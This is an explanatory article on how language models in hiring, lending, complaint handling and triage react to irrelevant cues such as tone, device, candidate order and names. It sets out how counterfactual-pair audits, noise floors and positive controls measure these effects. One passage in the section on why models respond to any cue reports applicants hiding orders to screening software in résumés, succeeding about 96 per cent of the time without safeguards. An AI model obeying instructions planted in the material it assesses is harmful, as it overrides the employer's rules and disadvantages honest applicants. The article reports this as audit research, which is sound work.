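# Language models that act on irrelevant details when judging people, and how to test for it

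## What incidental attributes are and how a test for them works

A large language model is a program trained on a large body of text to continue or answer text it receives. Organizations have begun to give these models descriptions of people and ask them to decide whether to interview an applicant, approve a loan, refund a customer or send a patient to intensive care. The decision should depend on the relevant facts in the description, but the description's tone, layout or place in a queue can also change it.

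In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B, a model that Google released in 2025, two versions of the same loan application. In both, the applicant earned $197,930 a year, had a credit score of 743 and wanted $73,937 for a vacation. He wrote that he had been "pretty good about handling my money" in the casual version and "diligently managing my finances" in the formal one. The model rejected the casual version, and its written reasoning called the vacation a "significant red flag". It approved the formal version, this time treating the vacation as a minor drawback outweighed by the applicant's finances.

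The rewrite changed slightly more than the tone. The formal version mentions a "much-needed" vacation for the applicant's family, while the casual one mentions relaxing and having great times. But across 1,490 applications altered in the same way, formal wording raised the model's approval rate by 4.4 percentage points.

### Incidental attributes, protected attributes and proxies

An *incidental attribute*, or cue, is a feature of a case or its presentation that should not affect the decision and is not on anti-discrimination lists. One example is the tone of a loan application. A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as race, sex or religion, whose use in decisions the law restricts. A *proxy* is an input that correlates with a protected attribute and can stand in for it.

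Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) formalize the underlying idea in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. For any job, they divide a candidate's attributes into relevant ones, which bear on performance, and irrelevant ones, which should not influence hiring. A sound screener must respond to the relevant attributes and keep its decision the same when only irrelevant ones differ. They call the second requirement discriminant validity, and a test for incidental attributes checks whether a model meets it. Their irrelevant attributes include race and gender as well as unrelated hobbies. Incidental attributes are the irrelevant ones that the law does not protect.

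The division between relevant and incidental attributes is made separately for each job, so no cue is incidental for all of them. Fluent Spanish is irrelevant to most programming jobs but essential for an interpreter. Castleman and colleagues also describe the division as an idealization, because real qualifications have no sharp boundaries between them. The division covers only a candidate's own attributes, so it leaves out the candidate's place in a list, which should matter no more than a hobby does.

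Some incidental attributes are also proxies for a group, such as a race, but the two categories are not the same. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), an audit of language models on real US mortgage applications, found that the models denied applications from minority neighbourhoods more often than applications with the same financial profile from White neighbourhoods. Race played no direct part in the decisions, but the neighbourhood acted as a proxy for it. Income also correlates with race in the United States, but it is not incidental because a lender has good reason to consider it. The file format of a résumé is incidental but has no obvious link to any group.

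### Three kinds of cue

Some cues correlate with a social group. Writing style is the clearest example, and the spelling of a name is another. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), a study of complaints to US financial firms, points out that vocabulary, grammar, formality and politeness vary with age, education and social class. A model that rewards polished prose can therefore disadvantage less educated people even if it is told nothing about their education.

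Other cues describe the person or their file but have no settled group meaning, such as the device used to apply, the file format and the résumé template. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, built 102 fictitious candidates and wrote each one's résumé in five forms: plain bullet points, a padded version, paragraphs, AI-polished prose, and a version with the disordered text that document-conversion software often leaves. A program checked that each rewrite kept the qualifications. The models scored every résumé separately, and Chen and Xiao compared the scores to see which of two candidates scored higher. Depending on the model, that result changed in 28 to 46 per cent of comparisons when the résumés were changed from the original form to another. The models were small and open, with at most about eight billion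 parameters, so the figures are a poor guide to the large systems of late 2026.

Other cues belong to the prompt, the text that a user or program sends to the model, and reveal nothing about the person. Examples are the order of the candidates and the letter or number that labels an option. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, had four models choose between two résumés and found that swapping the order significantly altered the choice. Such a change is called a *position effect*. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, measured the position effect in five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found it about as large as any effect of race or gender on the same rankings. Both were small, and being listed first raised a candidate by roughly a tenth of a place in a ranking of four.

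These kinds overlap. Vohra and Ravikiran use neighbourhood, along with hobbies, as an example of a detail with no bearing on the decision, and they match the neighbourhoods so that this stays true. *Hidden in the Reasons* uses neighbourhood to signal race. Which kind of attribute an address is therefore depends on the neighbourhoods the tester picks.

Names are worse, because swapping one for another changes several things at once. Names signal race and sex, and Vohra and Ravikiran concede that they also carry connotations of class, which their design cannot separate from race. Names also differ in how software splits them into tokens, the whole words or fragments of words that a language model processes. A rare name may be split into several tokens where a common one stays whole. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) cites earlier work in which a name's frequency, its length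 in tokens and the group it signalled each contributed to a model's bias.

Spanish fluency is a third ambiguous case. When Arcuschin and colleagues added it to résumés for a technical post at Meta that did not ask for a second language, the share of candidates recommended by the model QwQ-32B rose by 4 percentage points. The increase could reflect a preference for a useful skill or a response to a hint of ethnicity. A follow-up experiment suggested that the effect was partly ethnic or cultural, beyond a general preference for languages, but a recruiter could still argue that a second language is useful at an international firm.

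A cue that isn't associated with any group now may become associated with one later. If only people who can pay for a writing assistant send in polished résumés, AI polish becomes a sign of income. Sorting cues is still useful because it gives the tester an idea of who could be disadvantaged: a recognizable group, scattered individuals, or whoever comes last in the prompt. But the tester has to redo the sorting for each setting.

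### Why a language model can respond to any of them

An older credit-scoring program uses a fixed set of fields, so the applicant's prose style cannot affect the score if the builders leave it out. A language model has no such fields. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues describe systems that take in whole dossiers of résumés, essays and interview transcripts, with only high-level instructions about the task. Every token in the dossier can affect the answer, and nothing in the text marks which words the model may consider.

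A language model may not even distinguish evidence from instructions. Roy and colleagues point out that an employer's screening rules and a candidate's résumé may both reach the model as ordinary language. Some applicants exploit this by hiding orders to the screening software in their résumés. In Roy and colleagues' experiments, such orders succeeded about 96 per cent of the time without safeguards, and clearly separating rules, permissions and résumé text could bring that below 6 per cent. If a model can mistake an applicant's sentence for an employer's command, there is little reason to expect it to ignore the applicant's tone without being told to.

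Telling a model to ignore a detail may not stop the detail from affecting its judgment. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models have difficulty disregarding biasing information once they have it, and cannot accurately reproduce the decisions they would have made without it.

Deleting the detail works only if nothing else in the text reveals it. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from 801 real applications for teaching posts in Texas. The gaps between groups in the model's ratings hardly changed, and models could still infer the applicants' race and gender from the remaining text. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) draws on the same ability when it compares language models' inputs to the proxy features of older statistical systems.

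A given model may not respond to a given cue. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave five models four applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, the models declared a tie every time. That result is weaker than it looks, because the instructions allowed ties and the models could compare the otherwise identical texts side by side. A deployed system usually assesses one applicant at a time, or several who differ in many ways. Reliance on a cue therefore has to be tested for each model, task and format.

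### Bias, unfairness and chance

"Bias" has two senses, and reports on these tests often mix them. In the descriptive sense, which Arcuschin and colleagues adopt, a bias is a systematic shift in decisions caused by the presence or absence of some attribute. In the normative sense, it is unfairness or discrimination. A model that prefers error-free English when it screens copy editors is biased in the descriptive sense, but few people would object. Gemma 3 12B showed the same preference with loans. Given the same income and credit score, it rejected a request for $3,064 to cover legal expenses when the text was full of grammatical errors and approved it when the English was flawless. Across 2,191 applications, flawless English raised approvals by 3.5 points.

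Calling this unfair requires a further premise, for instance that grammar has no bearing on whether a borrower repays. The experiment cannot establish that premise, and Arcuschin and colleagues leave the judgement to whoever uses their method. Before running his test, Priest classed vocabulary, grammar and politeness as irrelevant to a complaint, the evidence and the harm as relevant, and coherence and chronology as relevant only to how easily a firm can process the complaint. Classifying the attributes in advance keeps a tester from declaring one irrelevant only after seeing that the model responds to it.

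A decision may also change by chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) twice gave a model exactly the same description of a patient with signs of heart damage. The model recommended intensive care the first time but not the second. The researchers ran sixteen invented cases ten times each, and 8.7 per cent of the pairs of runs on the same case disagreed. This rate of disagreement on identical text is the *noise floor*. A tester who had changed the heart patient's insurance status between the two runs, without measuring the noise floor, could easily have blamed the insurance for the different recommendation.

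The single reversal on the vacation loan might have been luck, because Arcuschin and colleagues collected one answer per version, at a setting that allows random variation. Luck is very unlikely to explain the shift over 1,490 applications, because if tone made no difference, reversals would have favoured the casual version about as often as the formal one, and they did not.

A model can show only a small systematic shift between groups and still be quite unstable in individual cases. In Priest's study of three systems, complaints written in the styles of different groups received monetary compensation at rates within half a percentage point of each other. Yet two style versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3 per cent of the time. Some of that difference is noise, but some may be real sensitivity to wording that helps one complainant and hurts another,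 and so cancels out in the average. Priest calls the group pattern profiling and the individual instability arbitrariness, and cites the philosophical argument that arbitrary decisions matter morally in their own right when one system makes them at scale. On that view, a process can be unfair without being biased in the descriptive sense.

### The counterfactual pair and its ancestor

The basic tool for these tests is the *counterfactual pair*, two versions of one case that differ only in the cue under test. The edit that turns one version into the other is called a *perturbation*. The tester submits both versions to the model, compares its decisions, and repeats this over many cases.

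Social scientists developed the design to study people. In a *correspondence experiment*, researchers send employers, landlords or officials fictitious applications that differ in a detail such as the name. The best-known example is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés and assigned the names at random. Résumés with White-sounding names drew 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The callback rates were about one in ten and one in fifteen, a difference of some three percentage points. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their own shifts of 2 to 5 percentage points as smaller than the 50 per cent, but that figure is a relative increase, not a difference in percentage points.

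Gaebler and colleagues applied the method to language models. They made eight versions of each of their 801 teaching applications, one for every combination of four races and two genders, and changed the name, pronouns and titles to match. They also asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, to check that the models had recognised them. In most cases the answer matched the intended one more than 90 per cent of the time. The eight models tested generally rated women and minority applicants moderately higher. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) uses twelve versions of a résumé. A placeholder replaces the employers' names in nearly all of its source résumés, so that a prestigious former employer cannot act as a cue.

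Models are easier to test than recruiters in one respect, because a model can judge the same résumé under two names in separate sessions, with no record of the other version, as often as the tester likes. A recruiter would notice the duplicate, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to compare averages over many employers.

Tone is harder to edit than a name. A program can replace a name automatically, but changing the tone means rewriting every sentence, which can also change the facts. Priest instructed two models to restyle complaints without changing any fact, then had two other models check a sample of the results. One checker found a material change of fact in 3.3 per cent of the sampled rewrites and the other in 11.7 per cent, and the two seldom flagged the same ones.

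The word "counterfactual" also overstates what the pair can show. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that swapping a description tests whether the model's decision stays the same when a string of text changes. It does not show how the model would have treated the person if their life had gone differently, since someone with a different education would differ in many ways besides how they write. For an audit, the narrower question is usually the right one, because the string is what the model receives.

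Correspondence experiments assume that two otherwise identical people from different groups should receive similar decisions, a premise Gaebler and colleagues state explicitly. Bertrand and Mullainathan could rely on the law for this premise when they tested for racial discrimination, but a tester who varies tone, device or file format has to argue that these details should not affect the decision.

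## Deciding whether a cue is irrelevant: devices and other data fields

A lender's software may give a language model extra data with a loan application, such as "submitted from an Android phone". Whether the model should ignore that data depends on which of three meanings of "irrelevant" is intended, and each meaning requires a different test.

The applicant's device may tell a lender nothing more about repayment once the lender has read the rest of the file. To show this, the tester needs to use records of past loans to forecast repayment with and without the device, then compare the accuracy of the forecasts. If including the device doesn't improve accuracy, any systematic change in decisions when the tester changes the device is an error.

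The device line may instead be predictive but impermissible to use. Android users might default more often, but a law, a company policy or a moral principle might still forbid the lender to hold that against them. Repayment records can't show whether such a rule applies, so the tester has to identify the rule, then check whether the device changes decisions and whether it stands in for a group that the rule protects.

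A data field may also be predictive and permitted, but given too much weight. For example, if borrowers who use a certain device are slightly riskier, a slightly higher bar might be justified, but the model might reject a third of them. A changed decision doesn't by itself show that the model is wrong in such cases, so the tester has to work out how large a change the evidence warrants and compare the model's change with it.

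In most experiments on language models, researchers assume their cues are irrelevant without first checking. That assumption is reasonable for politeness in a complaint, as in Priest's study, but harder to defend for a device.

### What a phone predicts about a borrower

The evidence on devices comes from a German online furniture shop that ships goods first and collects payment later. *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2018) analysed more than 250,000 purchases from October 2015 to December 2016. A customer counted as defaulting if the shop passed the claim to a debt collector after three reminders. Among customers with a credit score, 0.94 per cent defaulted, but the rate varied with details that the shop's website collects automatically.

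| Cue | Lower default rate | Higher default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Desktop computer: 0.74% | Mobile phone: 2.14% |
| Operating system | iOS (Apple): 1.07% | Android: 1.79% |
| Email provider | T-Online: 0.51% | Yahoo: 1.96% |
| Name in the email address | Yes: 0.82% | No: 1.24% |
| Time of order | Noon to 6 pm: 0.89% | Midnight to 6 am: 1.97% |
| Name and address typed in lower case | No: 0.84% | Yes: 2.14% |
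| Typing error in the email address | No: 0.88% | Yes: 5.09% |

Combining cues widened the gaps in default rates. Customers with a Mac and an email address from T-Online, an internet provider with affluent customers, defaulted 0.36 per cent of the time, compared with 4.30 per cent for Android users with a Yahoo address.

Berg and colleagues measured how well the cues together predict default by calculating how often a score ranks a random customer who paid above a random one who defaulted. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The credit bureau's score was right 68.3 per cent of the time, a model built only on the website's cues 69.6 per cent, and the two together 73.6 per cent. The cues and the credit score were almost unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.1. So the device is relevant in the sense that it helps predict default, at least for a lender who otherwise has only a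 credit score.

A lender who knows an applicant's income may learn less from the applicant's phone. Berg and colleagues think the device predicts default partly because it indicates customers' income, which the shop did not know. Whether a cue is predictive therefore depends on the other data in the file, so a tester has to check whether it still helps prediction given the fields the model will see.

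The differences are also larger in relative than in absolute terms, since more than 98 per cent of Android users paid. The shop's policy was to refuse customers with a predicted default rate above 10 per cent, and even the Android and Yahoo group averaged less than half that. A model that rejected most Android users would give the device far too much weight. But the table covers only customers the shop accepted after applying that policy, which used these same cues. Their furniture purchases averaged about €318, and the type of phone may predict default differently for a mortgage, in another country or ten years later. The data describe borrowers and don't show how language models use these cues.

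Schmidt and Stephens (2019), who advise companies on compliance with anti-discrimination law, discuss in *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* why a lender might still refuse to use such cues. Their first concern is that using device ownership may legally count as discrimination if it correlates with a protected attribute. An applicant can also open a new email account with their name in the address in a few minutes, which makes the prediction more favorable without making them more likely to repay. And a lender who has to explain a refusal would be telling the customer that "your name was not part of your email address", which doesn't tell them what to change about their finances.

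Schmidt and Stephens also hypothesize that the email address might predict default because it indicates who has a job, since company addresses usually contain the employee's name. If they are right, the cue is accurate on average but wrong about employees who apply from a personal address without their name in it. Asking applicants whether they have a job would be fairer to these employees and probably more accurate.

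### Devices, places and times in a model's prompt

No published experiment appears to have changed only the applicant's device, or only their email domain, in a language model's prompt and measured the effect on its decisions about people. A model could have learned the associations that Berg and colleagues found, since people write a good deal about who buys iPhones, but it is unknown whether any model uses them to judge applicants.

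Tests of location and time address the question more directly, but most of them, too, change more than the cue. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) took 220 emergency patients' records and added one sentence about a detail such as insurance, distance from the hospital or means of transport. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then rated each patient's urgency on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale that most US emergency departments use. Zhang wrote two opposite sentences for each of 32 details. For three-quarters of the details, the two sentences led to significantly different average ratings.

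The model treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of greater urgency. In the hospital's records, White patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients with equally urgent conditions, so this would favour White patients even if the model ignored race.

Zhang's sentences make the result hard to interpret, though. One patient "arrived by private car after recognizing his symptoms promptly", and the other "arrived by ambulance after experiencing delays in obtaining transportation", and a delay can matter medically. Ambulance patients may also be sicker on average. If so, the mode of arrival is predictive, and the question is how much weight it should get. Zhang chose the 32 details from earlier studies and from ChatGPT's suggestions of things that should not affect the rating, but did not check them against outcomes.

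In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models descriptions of children in an emergency department, first alone and then with one line of context, such as arrival on a weekday or during a busy night, or a home in a city or in the country. The prompt told the models to judge by clinical condition and listed arrival time, crowding and urban or rural residence among the invalid grounds. Adding a line still changed the rating 16 per cent of the time for one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. After further training on triage cases, this fell to 5 per cent.

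These rates pool arrival time and residence with race, insurance, psychiatric history and other details, so they do not show how much the time or place mattered. They also compare descriptions with and without an extra line, so some of the changes may come from the presence of the line, regardless of its content. Zhang found signs of this in details that moved the urgency rating in the same direction whether the sentence about them was favourable or unfavourable. To test the effect of the device, a tester should therefore compare "iPhone" with "Android" rather than with a blank. Vohra and Ravikiran made this kind of comparison with matched neighbourhoods, but their instructions made ties easy.

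The date can affect a model's answers even when it has no connection with the task. Many providers insert the current date into the system prompt, the instructions that precede the user's text and are often hidden from the user. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same test questions under every date in 2024. A model's accuracy differed between its best and worst dates by 2.5 percentage points on average for multiple-choice questions and by nearly 8 for school mathematics. No date was reliably better than another. They also tested GPT-5.1 twice a day over one real week. Its two scores on each day were identical, but scores differed between days by up to 4 points.

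None of those questions involved judging a person, but the result still matters for testing. Submitting the iPhone version on Monday and the Android version on Tuesday changes the day as well as the device, so a tester should submit both versions on the same day.

A date attached to the item being judged can have a larger and more consistent effect. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, when comparing two answers to a factual question, favoured the one labelled 2025 over the one labelled 1950. Swapping the labels shifted its verdicts by 30 per cent. But a recent date is arguably a good reason to trust a factual answer, so this too could be a predictive cue that the model weighs too heavily.

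### How much weight does the evidence warrant?

A tester can measure how much weight a model gives each field without knowing how much it should give. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) combined every value of about a dozen attributes to create 10,800 invented freelancers, then had Gemini 2.0 Flash score each one against 16 projects. A simple weighted sum of the attributes accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the scores, and the model penalised freelancers most for having too little experience or no history on the platform. Because the freelancers were invented, there are no work results to show whether those penalties were too heavy.

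Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, supply the missing standard by inventing the outcomes as well. They generated patients from a formula, so they knew exactly what each field predicted. In the main version, a patient has twelve numbers with medical-sounding names. Eight always contribute to the patient's true risk. The other four are proxies, whose values tend to be higher in one of two groups that the prompt never mentions. The researchers set how much the proxies contribute to risk, from nothing to about a third of its variation.

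The model first sees 80 earlier patients with their risk scores, which it can use to infer which fields matter. It then chooses which of two other patients to treat first. Wu and Xiao take one of the two, the target, and replace only the four proxy values with those the same patient would have had in the other group. They do this for 99 pairs of patients and show each pair in both orders, so that any preference for the patient listed first cancels out.

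Their measure of reliance is the *proxy-specific effect*:

proxy-specific effect = share of prompts in which the model picks the target with the higher group's values − share in which it picks the target with the lower group's values

This is an average effect, so shifts in opposite directions cancel out. An effect of 20 points means that changing the group makes the model pick the target in an additional 20 per cent of prompts.

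Wu and Xiao compare the model with two references that choose from the same altered patients. The first is the true rule, which always picks the patient with the higher real risk, though no one could learn it exactly from 80 examples. The second is a Bayesian linear regression, a standard statistical method, fitted to the same 80 patients that the model sees. It assumes that risk is a weighted sum of the fields plus random noise, starts from the guess that each weight is near zero, and revises the weights to fit the examples. A model shows *excess* if it relies on the proxies more than the reference does, and a *shortfall* if it relies on them less.

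The table gives the reliance of both references and four models, in percentage points, as the proxies become more predictive.

| | Proxies predict nothing | Weakly predictive | Moderately predictive | Strongly predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 0 | 6 | 17 | 27 |
| Regression on the 80 examples | 0 | 4 | 13 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 21 | 26 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 22 | 25 | 21 |
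| Qwen3.7-max | 25 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 | 32 | 32 | 32 |

In the first column, all four models relied on fields that predicted nothing, by 21 to 29 points, while a regression given the same examples did not. Each model's figure has a margin of error of roughly 5 to 8 points either way, far too small to explain the gap.

The rows for the models are almost flat. Wu and Xiao summarize this with a slope, the number of points a model's reliance rises for each point the regression's reliance rises. A model that adjusted fully would have a slope of 1. The slope was 0.05 when pooled over Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen, and over two sets of field names. GPT-5.6 Terra was less stable. In two more runs, its reliance on the useless fields averaged 21 points instead of 29, and its slope was 0.28.

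DeepSeek's results show why a shift can't be judged by its size alone. When the proxies predicted nothing, changing the group gained the target a net 48 of 198 choices (24 points) from DeepSeek and none from the regression. When the proxies were strongly predictive, the change gained it 42 choices (21 points) from DeepSeek and 46 (23 points) from the regression. A tester who measured only the shift would report nearly the same reliance both times, even though the first shift is entirely excess and the second is within about 2 points of what the examples warrant.

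DeepSeek deserves little credit for the second result, because its behaviour hardly changed and the right answer happened to change to match it. A model that added up all twelve numbers and picked the patient with the higher total would produce the same flat row, since the patients shown are the same in every column. The group difference in the results could therefore arise without the model having any attitude towards the groups, or even any awareness of them.

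Measuring accuracy would not have revealed the problem either. The models ranked patients more accurately as the proxies became predictive, but mostly because the true ranking had changed. When Wu and Xiao scored Qwen's old choices against the new true ranking, accuracy rose by 12 of the 15 points that Qwen gained in total.

### The effect of how a value is displayed

If the models treat bigger numbers as a sign of greater need, they should rely on a proxy less when the size of its values is hidden. Wu and Xiao tested this with proxies that predicted nothing. They sorted each proxy's values into four equal groups and showed these as either "level 1" to "level 4" or arbitrary two-letter codes. The codes distinguish the same four groups of patients but do not indicate which is highest.

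| Model | Reliance with ordered levels | Reliance with arbitrary codes | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 | 10.1 (3.0 to 17.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 (0.5 to 10.1) |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 | 16.7 (5.6 to 27.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 (−1.5 to 12.6) |

All four models relied less on the codes than on the levels, although for DeepSeek the difference could be chance. Qwen still relied on the codes by about 10 points, so order doesn't fully explain the reliance. The GPT-5.6 Terra result is an average of two runs. In the first, the model relied slightly more on the codes, so a tester who stopped there would have missed the effect.

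A field's name can also affect how much a model relies on it. Wu and Xiao gave the same useless numbers either biological names, such as "inflammation composite", or social ones, such as "community health index". When the prompt contained no examples and stated that higher values meant greater severity, the social names reduced reliance on the numbers by 7 to 21 points, depending on the model. The reduction could reflect caution about social data or the ordinary meaning of the names, since a high community health index sounds like good news. With 80 examples in the prompt, most of the reduction disappeared in Sonnet and GPT-5.6 Terra.

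These results suggest an easy way to check a field such as a credit tier or a neighbourhood deprivation score, which is to replace its ordered values with codes and see whether the model relies on it less. They do not suggest that unordered fields are safe. Wu and Xiao also gave Sonnet real records of diabetes patients and asked which of two should get a follow-up call first. They replaced the patient's insurer and source of admission with values typical of the other racial group, without showing race. Neither field had any weight in the rule that generated the risk scores, and replacing them moved Sonnet's choices by only 0.2 points.

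That result is weak evidence that the model ignores the insurer, because the replacement left the insurer indicator unchanged for 1,158 of the 1,200 patients. Wu and Xiao therefore added a *positive control*, a change that should alter the decision if the test can detect an effect. They switched the target's insurer from Blue Cross/Blue Shield, which is private, to Medicaid, the US public programme for people with low incomes, and changed the risk rule so that Medicaid patients were at higher risk. The true rule's choices moved by 10.4 points, while Sonnet's moved by 40.3. Sonnet had been able to use the insurer all along, and gave it nearly four times the warranted weight when it was informative.

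A device is more like "Medicaid" than like a two-letter code. "Android" has no place on a scale, but a model's training text describes the people who use it. A lender with repayment records could adapt Wu and Xiao's method to test whether a model over-weights the device. It would fit one regression to past loans, using the device and every other field the model receives, and then change the device in a set of applications. If switching from an iPhone to an Android phone lowered the regression's approval rate by 1 percentage point and the model's by 8, the model would be over-weighting the device by 7 points.

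That reference would be less certain than the one in the simulation. Wu and Xiao knew the true rule because they wrote it, whereas a lender observes repayment only from people it approved. The regression also started with information that real analysts lack, namely that risk was a weighted sum and how much noise to expect.

The simulation has other limits as a guide to deployed systems. The medical names were attached to invented numbers, so the models' medical knowledge could not help them. The models had to answer with only a patient number, and at least one, Qwen, had its reasoning switched off in the main comparison. Some of the apparent misplaced reliance may be difficulty in learning a formula from 80 rows of figures. When the prompt stated the weights, in a smaller version with six fields, Sonnet applied them consistently and its reliance on the useless proxies fell to zero. Wu and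 Xiao did not give the task to human clinicians, who might also read too much into "level 4".

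## Testing one cue: altering a case and measuring the change

Once a tester has decided that a cue should not affect a decision, the test takes six steps.

1. Collect cases like those the model will judge in use, preferably real ones.
2. Edit each case to make a counterfactual pair.
3. Give the model both versions in separate sessions, with the prompt and settings of the deployed system.
4. Submit some texts several times without changing them, to measure the noise floor.
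5. Change a fact that ought to matter, as a positive control.
6. Count the decisions that changed in each direction, and compare them with the changes between identical texts.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also recommend running the versions in random order and recording the time of each run. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so a tester who ran all the casual applications before the formal ones could mistake an update for an effect of tone.

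Priest's study of complaints is the most complete example of this procedure. He restyled real complaints, rescored 1,000 texts without changing them, and deliberately changed facts. He also wrote down his main hypotheses in advance and tested them once, on 1,000 complaints he had not used before.

### Four ways to alter a case

The simplest edits follow a rule that a program can apply, such as swapping neighbouring letters, doubling the spaces or putting words in capitals, so the tester knows exactly which characters changed. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages partly in this way. MIT News reports that they inserted typos and extra spaces to mimic how vulnerable patients might write.

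A careless rule for adding typos can change facts, for example by turning an income of $15,000 into $51,000 or one drug's name into another's. The program should leave numbers, names and technical terms alone, then check that they match in both versions. Typos also break familiar words into unfamiliar tokens, so a model may reject an application because it misread the text, not because it penalizes careless spelling. To find out which, the tester can give the model the misspelled version in a separate session and ask for the applicant's income and debts. If the answers are right, misreading is a less likely explanation.

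A template swap fills a gap in a fixed sentence, such as "The applicant applied from [device]". The rest of the text stays the same, but some fillings may sound odd. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) put racial adjectives into sentences and had models label each sentence positive, neutral or negative. Most of the models they trained for this task wrongly labelled sentences containing "White" as negative more often than the average for all groups. The researchers suspect the cause is unusual phrasing, because American writers often mention that a president is Black but seldom that one is White. The phrase "applied from a desktop computer" could cause the same problem in a loan file.

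The descriptions inserted into a case can also differ in length or grammar. Bellibatlu and colleagues had to correct an early design in which the line about a patient's limited English had a different form from the others. They now give every description the same grammar and number of words. They also include versions with a meaningless attribute or a rare word to measure how much the model reacts to the form of the line alone.

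Changing the tone of a text usually requires a language model to rewrite it. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3-8B to add words such as "maybe" and "sort of" so that patients sounded less sure. This can change the medical content, since a patient who says they "maybe" have chest pain is reporting something different from one who says they have it.

Rewriting also introduces unrequested changes. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score the quality of a text. One film review began with a vowel, was full of typos ("It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr"), and scored −7.6. When they had GPT-4o rewrite the review so that it no longer began with a vowel, GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A tester who compared these two texts would conclude that the reward model gives lower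 scores to texts that begin with a vowel.

The remedy is to rewrite the text twice and compare the two rewrites. When GPT-4o rewrote the new review to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. GPT-4o had corrected the typos in both rewrites, so comparing them correctly shows that the initial vowel has no effect. For a loan application, the tester would have a model make the casual original formal, then make the formal version casual again, and compare those two versions.

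The method works if the rewriter makes the same accidental changes in both directions, and if the effect of those changes on the score doesn't depend on the cue. The first condition may well fail when the cue is tone. A model told to write formally corrects the grammar, while one told to write casually may add slang or errors, and these changes don't cancel out. The tester is then measuring the effect of formal, correct English, and should describe the result that way.

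Different rewriters also produce different texts from the same instructions. One of Priest's systems gives a probability for each remedy. Across versions of one complaint, systematic differences between his two rewriting models accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in the system's probability of a payment. The social styles they were imitating accounted for 1.6 per cent. A tester who uses only one rewriter can't tell whether a change in the result comes from the style or from the rewriter's habits.

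A factorial design varies several cues at once and tests every combination. Four cues with two values each give sixteen versions of a case. The tester can then estimate each cue's main effect, which is its average effect over all the combinations, and the interactions, which show whether one cue changes the effect of another. Hoffmann and colleagues built their freelancer profiles this way. Apparent gender and ethnicity had little effect on average, but the model weighted signs of competence differently for different groups, a difference that a test varying only the name would have missed.

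A program assembles the profiles from fixed parts, so their facts are easy to check, but some combinations are implausible or impossible. Hoffmann and colleagues avoided some of these, for instance by giving no client ratings to freelancers who had never completed a project. Changing one detail of an existing case can also produce unusual combinations. Arcuschin and colleagues gave an applicant called Miguel Garcia a Hindu affiliation, a pairing that is possible but rare enough to attract attention by itself.

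### Checking the facts and the wording

A program can compare the amounts and dates in the two versions, but other changes are harder to find. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a study of edited product reviews, lists rewrites that altered the price, the identity of the product or what caused what. To catch such changes, a person or a second model has to read both versions and list every factual difference.

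The tester should also measure how well the checking model catches changes of fact. Priest mixed deliberate changes of fact into the texts he sent to his two checking models, which caught 98 and 99 per cent of these changes. But the two models seldom agreed on subtler changes, so he also recalculated his results without any rewrite that either had flagged. For GPT-4o-mini, the share of pairs with different decisions about money fell only from 5.0 to 4.7 per cent, so the flagged changes explained few of the different decisions.

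Even an edit that preserves the facts changes the wording as well as the cue, and the wording alone may change the decision. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed 14.9 per cent of the time. When they only paraphrased a sentence, the answer changed 14.1 per cent of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9 per cent figure is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

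One proposal is to compare every edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the tokens, because the amount of rewording can itself affect the answer. A small Llama model, asked whether a patient could manage at home, changed its answer in 6 per cent of cases when the paraphrase changed 5 per cent of the tokens, and in 14 per cent of cases when the paraphrase changed 60 per cent.

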